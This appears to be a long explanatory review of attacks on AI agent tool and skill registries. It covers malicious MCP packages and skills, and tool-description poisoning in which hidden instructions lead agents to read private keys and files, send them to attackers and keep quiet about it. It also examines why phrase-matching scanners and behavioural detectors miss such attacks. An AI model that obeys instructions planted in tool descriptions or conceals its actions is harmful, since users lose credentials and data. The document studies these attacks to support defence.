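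Phishing training did little to protect employees in two large studies. Grant Ho and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training pages shown after someone clicked a simulated phishing link didn't make employees more resistant, and may have made them less so. Reporting worked better, because employees' combined reports of suspicious emails detected new campaigns quickly. This suggests a registry might gain more from an easy way to report a suspicious tool than from advice to read descriptions carefully,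 though neither study involved choosing tools for an agent.

### Real look-alikes

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. In September 2025 developers could install an npm package called `postmark-mcp` to connect it to AI agents. The package had the name they would expect, so no one had to mistype anything to install it. It worked, and its first 15 versions were harmless, which earned trust much as Jia Tan's early work did at xz Utils. Then the publisher, who had no connection with Postmark, added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The security company Koi Security discovered this after its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour.

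Early in 2026, attackers targeted OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands there. Its users get most of their skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Attackers flooded ClawHub with malicious skills in a campaign that Koi Security named ClawHavoc. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that the service, which checks files for malware, had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by February 2. Hundreds had malicious characteristics, though some of those were only carelessly made. One publisher, "hightower6eu", accounted for 314 skills, all malicious.

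Users saw skills for everyday jobs such as tracking finances, analysing social media and updating software. The set-up instructions included downloading and running another program, which on a Mac stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Honest skills often have set-up steps too, so this looked normal. No antivirus engine flagged the package for one skill, "Yahoo Finance", which contained almost no code. VirusTotal caught it with a language model that summarised what the skill would do, including the download from an untrusted source.

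The attackers used a real brand name or an ordinary description, so a spelling check wouldn't have helped here. The publisher's record would have been more useful. One account with more than 300 skills on unrelated subjects, nearly all with the same kind of set-up step, looks much stranger than any one of its skills. That pattern is visible to the registry but not to a user who opens a single listing.

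The campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, was closer to traditional typosquatting. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers copied existing skills and published them under look-alike names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had a good number of downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords and access keys and send them out. Anyone who reviewed the early version would have seen a harmless skill, so the review would have protected them only if they stayed on that version.

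Zenity's researchers also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty packages whose names someone was apparently reserving for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity reported, but users who had already installed them still have to delete their own copies.

A more recent campaign used names that were openly different from the originals. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills since July 2026. One was called `ponytail-improved`, after a skill called `ponytail`. The new name is nine characters longer, so a check for near-misspellings would not flag it. Developers often publish improved versions of one another's work, so the name also has an innocent explanation. The security company AIR found the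 campaign. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh with three independent security audits, all marked as passed. Most participants in the MCP study said they trusted this sort of assurance.

### How many skills are malicious

In October 2026 VirusTotal published figures from a much larger collection of 35,878 skills. It classed 6,637 of them as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code; the harmful part was a plain-language instruction in the documentation (*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, 2026). Only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%, hid the instruction from a person reading the file in a browser or editor. This is a minimum because VirusTotal counted only cases where the passage it had flagged was hidden. In most of the rest, a reviewer who opened the files could see the harmful text or code, even if it looked routine. Imitation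 was therefore far more common than concealment, at least among the skills that VirusTotal recognised as malicious.

Some of the names in the collection don't resemble any brand. Four malicious skills were called `api-helper`, and another, `agent-hardening`, was described as a read-only security audit. These names describe a job, so checking them against a list of popular packages probably wouldn't flag them.

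The 18.5% share of malicious skills in VirusTotal's collection is a poor estimate of the share in a registry, because people submitted those skills to a malware-checking service and may be more likely to submit files they already distrust. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that the security company ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills and classed just over 3,000 as malicious and around 25,000 as suspicious. That's a malicious share of about 0.3%, more than fifty times lower. The two companies probably also drew the line between malicious and merely risky in different places. ESET's figure is likely to be closer to the share that someone browsing a large public registry would encounter.

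### Downloads and victims

Reports of these attacks usually give a large number that is easy to mistake for the number of victims. Xcitium's *OpenClaw’s Top Skill* reports almost 7,000 downloads of the malicious OpenClaw skills. The other campaigns have similar figures.

| Campaign | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | About 1,500 a week | Downloads, according to Koi Security |
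| OpenClaw skills | Almost 7,000 | Downloads, according to Xcitium |
| Copies on skills.sh | More than 1.7 million | Total installs of one family of skills, according to Zenity Labs |
| "Improved" coding skills | 487 | Public code repositories with the malicious files, according to AIR |

None of these figures is a count of people who lost data. TechRadar reports that Zenity couldn't tell how many people had fallen victim and that the 1.7 million installs weren't unique users, although the headline refers to "more victims than ever". Of the 487 repositories, 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users can make with one click. Koi Security's estimate that `postmark-mcp` had affected about 300 organisations depends on an assumption about what share of the downloads were in active use.

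Tschacher's experiment gives some idea of how far the two kinds of number can differ. He received 2.6 requests for every address, and an address may belong to an automated script that reinstalls the same package every day. Downloading the "Yahoo Finance" skill did no harm until the user or agent also ran the program in the set-up instructions. Download counts can also be too low. Edge notes that Bengtson's count of 530,950 installs leaves out every copy that companies had made for their own internal registries.

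Nearly all the figures on these campaigns come from companies that sell security products and benefit when a threat looks large. They have less room to exaggerate whether a particular skill is malicious, because VirusTotal publishes identifiers that other researchers can use to look up the same files. The number of people harmed is much harder for an outsider to check. In *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, Pogorelec (2026) reported a new count from the security company Acronis in November, which added hundreds of malicious skills to those already known but doesn't show how many people ran one.

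## Poisoned tool descriptions and a scanner that looked for known phrases

People who choose a tool by its description risk picking a malicious one. The description can also do harm after they choose, because the model reads it too. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) named this attack tool poisoning and demonstrated it with a tool that adds two numbers.

The tool's code did the sum correctly, but its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer, including a key for logging in to other machines, and to pass the contents to the server through an extra input. Invariant Labs connected the tool to Cursor, a popular AI code editor, and the agent read the files and sent them. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded version left out the key.

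In a second experiment, the agent was connected to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description contained instructions about the email tool, and the agent followed them, sending every message to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool never had to run, because its description was already in the model's context. Invariant Labs argued that MCP's security model depends on tool descriptions being trustworthy. In effect, a user who connects a server lets its author instruct the model, even on how to use other people's tools.

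Neither description would have fooled someone who read it. A calculator has no use for a login key, and the text included an instruction for the model not to mention what it was doing. The attack would probably have failed if Cursor had shown users the full text or if the model had not followed the instructions.

Invariant Labs proposed remedies that suit this kind of attack. Applications should show users the whole description and mark which parts the model sees. They should also pin the version of each tool and compare checksums, so that a publisher can't change a description after the user approves it.

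### A description changed after approval

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a version of the attack in which the malicious text more closely imitates a normal tool description. A finance team builds an agent to help with suppliers' invoices and connects it to an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the server without a separate security review. Later, a developer updates the tool's description but leaves its name and the summary shown to users unchanged. The new description contains an instruction, placed among what looks like formatting guidance, to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and send a summary of them with the next request, supposedly to help detect fraud.

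When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a sensible answer but also sends the invoices to the server's owner. The agent has permission to take each step. The user never sees the new description, so the attack still depends partly on concealment. But a hurried reviewer who did see it might approve it, because sending extra data to a fraud check sounds reasonable, unlike sending a login key to a calculator.

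The scenario is an illustration. Microsoft reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it doesn't identify any of the companies, and the article promotes Microsoft's security products. Microsoft mainly advises reviewing a changed description as strictly as a change to the system prompt, which would at least have meant that someone saw the new text. It also recommends checking descriptions for commands that don't belong in documentation. That is hard because Anthropic and GitHub encourage honest developers to put commands in tool descriptions.

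### How a scanner matches phrases

A phrase-matching scanner works like the search function in a word processor, except that it searches for a long list of phrases at once. Many scanners use YARA, a format that malware analysts developed for writing rules to search files. Cisco's *Advanced Features*, part of the documentation for its security scanners, gives an example of a rule that a company might write to find tools that mention its internal test site. The rule lists two web addresses and matches if either appears in the text. It also has a severity level and a one-line description, which the scanner displays as the title of the finding.

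A rule against tool poisoning works the same way, but it looks for phrases from attacks instead of addresses. The easiest attacks to find phrases in are the ones researchers have published. Honest documentation is full of words such as "always" and "must", so it is better to choose a distinctive phrase from a known attack.

Cisco's scanner for MCP servers seems to contain a rule of this kind. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner's rule against coercive descriptions fires only on certain exact phrases. One of them includes the name that Invariant Labs gave to the extra input in its adding tool, so whoever wrote the rule presumably had that example in mind. The rule will catch anyone who copies the example, but an attacker who writes a new description has no reason to use that name.

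Rule writers can make rules broader, but this causes more false alarms. Cisco's related scanner for skills lets users choose between strict, balanced and permissive settings. The permissive setting reduces false alarms partly by turning off a general rule for detecting prompt injection.

### A scanner and a behavioural detector on the same servers

King and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, tested whether a record of what an agent's programs do on a computer reveals attacks that the text doesn't. They took 31 real MCP servers and wrote malicious changes to their code, as if an attacker had taken over the packages. They then had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 perform ordinary tasks with both the original and the altered servers. Each session ran in its own isolated container, with fake passwords and no route to a real attacker.

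For every session they saved the tool definitions the server sent, the agent's transcript and a log of system calls. A system call is a request from a program to the kernel. A program must make one to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, whatever its documentation contains.

A session counted as harmful only if the server was malicious and the records showed that the attack had taken effect, for instance that a program had opened a password file and then sent data out. By this definition, 731 sessions were harmful and 1,140 were not.

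Cisco's scanner checked the tool definitions using all ten of its bundled sets of YARA rules, but not its AI judge. The behavioural detector was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that King and colleagues had trained to classify sessions from a summary of the system calls, and it was not given the tool descriptions.

| 731 harmful sessions | Detector flagged | Detector missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
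| Scanner flagged | 115 | 1 | 116 |
| Scanner missed | 602 | 13 | 615 |
| Total | 717 | 14 | 731 |

The scanner's recall was 15.9% and the detector's was 98.1%. The detector caught 602 of the 615 sessions that the scanner missed, so 13 got past both.

Three other detectors, which used the tool definitions and transcripts as well as the system calls, also did much better than the scanner. Two were statistical models, which missed 49 and 51 of the sessions that the scanner also missed. The third, a larger language model that King and colleagues hadn't trained for the task but had shown 14 example sessions, missed 155 of them.

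The scanner also flagged 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions, so on these figures it was no better than chance. The figures slightly understate its usefulness, because some of those sessions involved a malicious server that the agent had loaded but never used. King and colleagues count an alarm in such a session as false because nothing bad happened, but someone deciding whether to install the server would want that alarm.

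### Two reasons for the misses

Some of the altered servers had poisoned descriptions that contained the same kind of instruction as the published attacks, but in different words. A person would have recognised the resemblance, but the scanner searches for specific strings, which these descriptions didn't contain.

King and colleagues made 82 malicious versions of the servers, and in 52 of them the tool definitions were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. They had changed only the code, so that the server might secretly log requests or read a password file while it did its normal job. A scanner that reads only definitions must give such a server the same verdict as the original. If it flags the altered version, it is reacting to something that was already in the original text, so some of the scanner's 116 catches may have been luck.

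This second kind of failure is concealment rather than imitation. The altered server keeps the description its honest developer wrote, and the harmful part is in code that the scanner never looks at. Better rules would help with reworded descriptions but not with unchanged ones. Invariant Labs' suggestion of comparing descriptions with an approved copy wouldn't help either, since these would match. Pinning the version of the whole package would help if the user had approved it before the attacker got in, but it can't stop the code from changing on a remote server that somebody else runs.

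King and colleagues don't break down the 615 missed sessions by cause, so their experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to wording. A smaller test does, because all the harm in it was in the text. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified rules from Cisco's scanner on 142 tool descriptions. The 48 poisoned descriptions came from a research collection, and most of the 94 harmless ones came from well-known developers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian.

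The rules flagged 10 of the 48 poisoned descriptions, a recall of 21%, and 6 of the 94 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 6%. So the rules do poorly even when the text contains all the information needed to detect the poisoning. Mattsson and colleagues left the rules unchanged to show how much such rules depend on constant updating by hand. The test probably wasn't hard, since several classifiers they had trained on similar examples classified every description correctly.

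### What the other engines might add

Both tests used only part of Cisco's product. According to Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, the tool combines the YARA rules with an AI judge and a commercial detection service, and users can run these together or separately. Cisco argues that a scanner needs to understand context and meaning, so it would probably expect the rules alone to miss a lot.

An AI judge would probably recognise some of the reworded demands. But *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which compares several ways of finding flaws in MCP servers, reports that Cisco's judge, which read the tools' descriptions but not their code, labelled some legitimate tools unsafe merely because they were powerful. A tool that deletes files or runs commands sounds dangerous even when the user wants it to do that. And if an attack leaves the description unchanged, neither the rules nor a judge that reads only the description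 can detect it.

Cisco later added an option that analyses the server's source code when it is available. In principle, that could catch the unchanged descriptions, though King and colleagues didn't test it. Combining engines also means deciding what to do when they disagree, which they often do. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners all flagged only 446 of the 24,148 skill listings that at least one of them had flagged.

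### How far to trust the behavioural detector

The detector's 98% recall is impressive but shouldn't be expected outside the laboratory. King and colleagues trained the detector on other sessions with the same types of attack and tested it only on attacks whose effects appeared in the records. A malicious server that only returns a false answer may make no unusual system calls, and they didn't count such cases among the 731.

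The detector may also have learned details specific to this experiment, because its summaries included the internet addresses and temporary file names that each session used. In a separate test on attack types absent from its training, it ranked a harmful session above a harmless one about 92% of the time. When King and colleagues hid the addresses and file names, this fell to 62%, where guessing would achieve 50%. Retraining the detector on summaries without those details raised the figure to 76%. An address can be useful evidence, but a real attacker can easily get a new one.

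More importantly, the detector reads the log after the session is over. It can help a company discover that a server stole a password, but too late to prevent the theft. A scanner that reads descriptions can at least flag a poisoned one before anyone uses the tool.

Watching behaviour doesn't automatically separate harmful sessions from harmless ones, either. King and colleagues also tried the standard rules of Falco, an open-source program that monitors Linux computers for suspicious activity. It flagged every session, including the harmless ones. Falco's rules are meant for servers, where it's unusual for a program to open a command line, read sensitive system files or write hidden temporary files. A coding agent does all three in ordinary work. The typical harmful session also looked much like the typical harmless one. Sessions in both groups started a median of seven programs, and the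 groups differed mainly in a minority of extreme sessions.

### Seven applications, four attacks

An MCP client, the application that connects the model to its tools, has a chance to stop a poisoned description that the scanner missed. It can show the user the text, warn about a risky call or refuse to make it. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven clients in November 2025. They connected each one to malicious servers on their own machines and tried four attacks, which aimed to read private files, secretly log the user's activity, show a misleading link, and download and run a script.

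| Client | Read files | Log activity | Misleading link | Run script | Warned users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded | Yes |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Partly |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Partly |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Partly |
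| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial | Partly |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | No |

"Partial" means the attack ran with some limit or warning, or could have worked in other circumstances. Continue, for example, created the misleading link but showed the real address when the user hovered over it.

Cursor did worst, with four successful attacks and no warnings. Huang and colleagues considered Claude Desktop and Cline the safest. Cline recognised the file-reading attack as an injection and explained its concerns to the user. Cline and Cursor both ran the remote script, but only when explicitly told to and only if the address didn't look suspicious, so that result partly reflects how readily the clients obey their users.

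None of the seven clients systematically scanned tool descriptions when the user added a server. Cline and Gemini CLI made some checks, and the other five made none. Much of the protection came from the model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the file-reading attack because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to carry it out, so a user who switched to a more compliant model might lose that protection without noticing. The client also matters, since Claude Code used the same model but only partly resisted the attack. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test by accident, because they run in a text terminal, where the attack couldn't produce a clickable link.

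These versions are now more than a year old, so the ranking is a poor guide to which client to use today. The attacks were also crude. The file-reading test reuses Invariant Labs' published example almost word for word, seven months after it appeared, which gave developers plenty of time to prepare. A client that blocks it can resist a copied attack, but none of the four tests comes close to showing whether the same client would have stopped the invoice request in Microsoft's scenario.

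### The case for phrase rules

Phrase rules still have advantages. Cisco's rules run without a paid account or a language model, and they can check saved tool definitions without connecting to the server. A registry could run them on every new upload and every update.

When a rule flags a tool, the developer can also see which rule fired and which phrase triggered it, and a reviewer can usually settle the matter in a minute. The language model that King and colleagues trained outputs only "benign" or "malicious". Rules also give the same result every time, and an attacker can't talk them into ignoring a match, which is a risk with an AI judge.

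Attackers do reuse wording, at least their own, as "hightower6eu" did across hundreds of ClawHub skills. Once someone identifies the first skill in such a batch, a rule based on its wording may find many of the others within minutes. Without the rule, every near-verbatim copy of a published attack would work until a more computationally intensive check caught it.

Treating a pass as a sign of safety is a mistake, because a user learns almost nothing from a clean result. If 1% of the tools in a registry have poisoned descriptions and the rules perform as they did for Mattsson and colleagues, about 3% of flagged tools will be malicious, so a flag is a reason to look more closely. Among the tools that pass, about 0.85% will be malicious, which is only slightly below the 1% in the registry as a whole.

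## One skill registry, three scanners: the ClawHub data

ClawHub, the skill registry hit by the ClawHavoc campaign, ran three scanners on nearly every skill in May 2026. Running several scanners helps if each one catches harmful skills that the others miss. But each scanner also raises its own false alarms, and someone has to decide what to do with a skill that only one of them flags.

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the results for 67,453 skills from a May 31, 2026 snapshot of the registry. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, whose teams built and run ClawHub's checks. NVIDIA also makes one of the three scanners.

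### What each scanner inspects

VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about seventy antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known bad ones. Only about a fifth of the skills in the published data include any file besides the instructions, and only a tenth include code, so the engines often have little to recognise.

The second scanner uses static analysis, which examines files without running them. It searches text and code for patterns such as commands that execute other code, exposed passwords and installations from untrusted sources.

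The third scanner, SkillSpector, is NVIDIA's open-source program for checking agent skills. NVIDIA's May 2026 description, *SkillSpector*, lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, from hidden instructions to missing permission declarations. The scanner's first stage applies fixed rules to every file. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the optional second stage, which uses a language model. Three model-based analysers each look for particular problems, such as a mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does. The model then rechecks all the findings, including those from the fixed rules, and discards any it can't confirm.

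SkillSpector adds up points for the remaining findings. A critical finding is worth 50 points and a high-severity one 25, and the total rises by 30% if the skill contains an executable script. Any score above 50 results in a "DO NOT INSTALL" recommendation. A skill with two high-severity findings scores 50 and gets a "CAUTION", but if it also has a script, it scores 65 and gets a "DO NOT INSTALL".

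The effect of SkillSpector's second stage depends heavily on which language model it uses. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the stage cut the false-positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0% with one model but raised it to 22.2% with GPT-5.4.

ClawHub has changed its scanners since the snapshot. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the registry's audit page now combines SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and a risk analysis.

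### How often the scanners agreed

| | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% |
| At least one scanner | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| All three scanners | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the 35,600 flagged skills, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner. SkillSpector was that scanner in 26,527 cases, so the 81.9% mostly reflects how many more skills SkillSpector flags than the other two.

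Koc and colleagues also measured the overlap between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The highest overlap was 10.4%, between static analysis and SkillSpector, even though SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged. If it had flagged all of them, the overlap would still have been only 13.5%, because SkillSpector flagged so many others. The 6.5% overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis is stronger evidence of disagreement, because those two scanners flagged similar numbers of skills but mostly different ones.

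Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is calculated as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of skills on which two scanners gave the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed if they had flagged the same numbers of skills independently of each other. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

VirusTotal and static analysis agreed on 87.4% of skills. Both passed more than nine skills in ten, so two unrelated scanners with the same flag rates would have agreed on 86.7% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670), or 0.054. It was 0.045 for VirusTotal and SkillSpector and 0.082 for static analysis and SkillSpector. All three values are "slight" agreement on the usual scale, which uses that label for values up to 0.20.

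### Suspicious skills and malicious ones

ClawHub also gives each skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it. For each verdict, the percentages below show the share of skills that a scanner flagged.

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
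| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, a smaller share than it flagged among the clean skills. VirusTotal did the reverse. Koc and colleagues attribute this to what each scanner inspects. Malware is usually in bundled code, which antivirus engines scan, while a suspicious skill more often gives an agent too much power or doesn't disclose what it can do. One of their examples, a controller for Roku television devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer, is a genuine tool, but it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its documentation doesn't properly disclose.

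The explanation is plausible, but missing results may account for part of the pattern. The table counts a missing result as no flag, and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills. Some of the 192 malicious skills it didn't flag may be among those 1,247.

A bigger problem is that an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of the verdicts, and the published data contain no human labels. The model also received the three scanners' results before it decided, along with information about the skill's publisher and history. If VirusTotal reported malware and GPT-5.5 then called the skill malicious, the model may have relied on VirusTotal, so the 72.8% doesn't measure VirusTotal's recall. Koc and colleagues raise a similar concern about SkillSpector, because its findings and the final verdict both depend on language models, which may share biases.

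The "malicious" verdict also covers skills that may not harm the person who installs them. One skill got it for openly promoting ways around websites' bot detection, which may be a good reason to remove it from a registry.

### Two people check 180 skills

*After the Party* compared scanners with human judgement on a later snapshot of ClawHub, from June 2026. Its three scanners were VirusTotal, static analysis and an AI-based scanner that may not be SkillSpector. Their results differed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three checked.

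Two people with software security experience then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, such as a risk to privacy or money, but not just because it had access to something sensitive. They flagged 69 skills and passed 111.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of flags that people agreed with |
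|---|---|---|---|
| AI-based scanner | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

People would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, so a skill with three clean results could still need a closer look.

These rates apply to the pool of 276 skills from which the 180 were drawn. The study could include a skill only if its latest version exactly matched an archived copy from March, so the pool is older and more stable than the registry as a whole. VirusTotal also did poorly partly because the two people were asked whether a skill deserved a review, whereas antivirus engines look for malware, which such a skill may not contain.

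### Why honest skills trigger alarms

Workloft, a company that runs its own AI agents, tried SkillSpector on the skills its agents already used. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, September 2026) reports that nearly all of the 15 were official plugins from the agents' own vendors. SkillSpector flagged one plugin for prompt injection because a rule matched a well-known attack phrase, which the plugin quoted as an example in a passage meant to prevent prompt injection. The passage warned the agent that a folder's name might look like an instruction and told it to treat such names as plain text.

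A larger test followed in November, when Alfred and Bob (2026) scanned 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files for *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*. They read all 276 findings that SkillSpector rated high or critical, and none pointed to anything malicious. Seven were accurate, such as warnings about broad settings that the company had chosen on purpose, and the other 269 were false. The false findings came from documentation, test files, uninstall instructions and more skills that quoted an attack to forbid it. SkillSpector also flagged the company's own security checks, because they contained the password patterns they were meant to block.

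Both tests used only the fixed rules, without the language model that is meant to remove false alarms. Since Workloft's skills seem to have been harmless, nearly every serious alarm was bound to be false. To see what the scanner would catch, Alfred and Bob planted ten malicious skills. Blocking anything with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them, but also 41 of the 107 harmless items. At those rates, if 0.3% of skills are malicious, as ESET's figures suggest, only about one in 140 blocked skills would be malicious. SkillSpector's own threshold, a score above 50, would have let four of the ten malicious skills through.

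Scanners struggle because honest and malicious skills often need the same abilities. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block harmless skills. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, settings or other data on the user's computer. One scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls through an online service because the skill sent its API key to the company that had issued the key, which is how such a skill normally logs in. The security documentation for *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for researchers, lists this as a systematic false alarm.

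Another 10% of the findings concerned text that sounded like an attempt to take control of the agent. In nearly half of these cases, the instruction was part of the skill's job. One skill included an instruction to continue to the next phase without asking the user, which is normal for a multi-step automated process.

In the ClawHub data, some alarms barely distinguish suspicious skills from clean ones. SkillSpector reported data exfiltration, the sending of data to an outside party, in 2.9% of clean skills (1,196) and 3.9% of suspicious ones (996). An email summariser has to send its summary somewhere, so the alarm is useful only if the reviewer also knows where the user wanted the data to go.

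According to OpenClaw's documentation, "Powerful behavior is not automatically bad." ClawHub's audit is supposed to check whether a skill's power is expected, disclosed and proportionate to its purpose. SkillSpector's recommendations are much blunter. In a crawl that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, it advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which it had results.

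### Reading a skill together with its project

Many skills belong to a larger software project, whose other files can explain why a skill needs a password or runs a command. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how many scanner alarms would still seem justified after examining the whole project. They collected 238,180 skills from ClawHub, two other marketplaces and GitHub, mostly in early 2026.

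They also found little agreement among scanners outside ClawHub. Five scanners had all checked the same 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. Skills in popular projects weren't flagged less often. On skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 21% of the skills in projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks), compared with 19% overall.

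Holzbauer and colleagues then selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based analysis had flagged as serious. For each one, they gave a language model excerpts from the project's README and code and had it assess whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. Of 2,887 skill-project combinations, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

This result probably makes the scanners look worse than they are. The 15 are cases where the project itself looked suspicious, so a harmful skill inside an honest-looking project could pass. An attacker can copy someone else's honest-looking project, and Holzbauer and colleagues accept that a sophisticated attacker could build one that hides malicious behaviour. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all harmless. That is reassuring, but a sample of 18 would contain no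 harmful projects about 15% of the time even if one in ten were harmful. The 0.52% can't be applied to ClawHub, because Holzbauer and colleagues had to leave its skills out of this step, as ClawHub hosts them itself without a link to a GitHub project.

A more selective detector can do much better than the 0.52% suggests. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that its detector flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and that two of the researchers read each one and confirmed 400 as malicious. Many of the others were harmless skills that installed software from the internet or logged in to a remote service.

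Holzbauer and colleagues put the cost of reading the project at about one cent per skill, or a fifth of that if the model's provider can reuse the parts of the prompt that don't change. A registry could afford to do this for every flagged skill, but a respectable project doesn't prove that the skill is safe.

### Are the scanners complementary?

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because each inspects something different, and that this isn't a defect. They say a registry should therefore use the scanners in layers and show users the evidence from each. They are partly right, since an antivirus engine can't check whether a publisher has disclosed what a skill does, and a scanner that reads instructions has no information about a file's reputation.

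But low overlap is poor evidence that the scanners are specialists, because unreliable scanners also overlap little. If each scanner had picked its actual number of skills at random, about 87% of the flagged skills would have had only one flag, compared with the real 81.9%. All three scanners would have flagged 0.25% of all skills, compared with the real 0.69%. The scanners agree more than chance would predict, but these figures alone can't show whether they are specialized or just unreliable.

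Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector three times on the same skills, with the same settings and language model. Its verdict changed for 12% to 57% of the skills, depending on the collection, and most often for skills from real registries. They used a fairly small model, so ClawHub's version may be more consistent. Still, a scanner whose verdicts change this often between identical runs will also disagree with other scanners by chance.

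Scanners can also appear to disagree because they use different names for the same thing. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners' reports on 317 malicious skills and sorted the reported risks by attack method. In 82.4% of the skill-method combinations, only one scanner had reported the method. In one skill, however, two scanners had flagged the same command, which downloads a script and runs it. One filed it as a supply-chain attack and the other as data exfiltration, so the same line counted as two findings.

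A fairer way to test whether scanners complement each other is to check whether a second scanner finds harmful skills that the first one missed. The rates in *After the Party* allow a rough version of this test. They imply that people would have flagged about 107 of the 276 skills in the pool. The AI-based scanner flagged about 65 of those 107, and all three scanners together flagged about 70. VirusTotal and static analysis added about 25 flags to find the extra five or so. Picking 25 skills at random from those the AI-based scanner had passed would have found about six.

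On this evidence, the other two scanners added almost nothing. But the numbers are small, and the pool may have contained little known malware, which is what VirusTotal detects best. A registry still has good reason to run antivirus engines, since missing a known password stealer would be hard to excuse.

Even if the scanners are complementary, a registry needs a rule for combining their flags. Blocking every skill with at least one flag would have removed more than half of ClawHub in May 2026. Blocking only the skills that all three scanners flagged would have removed 468. Those would have included at most 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206. A skill that every scanner passes may still be malicious because, as Gao and colleagues point out, scanners that look for the same methods may all miss the same attack.

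Koc and colleagues suggest that people label a sample of ClawHub skills, weighted towards those the scanners disagree on. The labels would show how often a flag raised by only one scanner is right, and which scanner's flags a reviewer with limited time should read first.

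## Trained detectors and AI judges tested on MaliciousSkillBench

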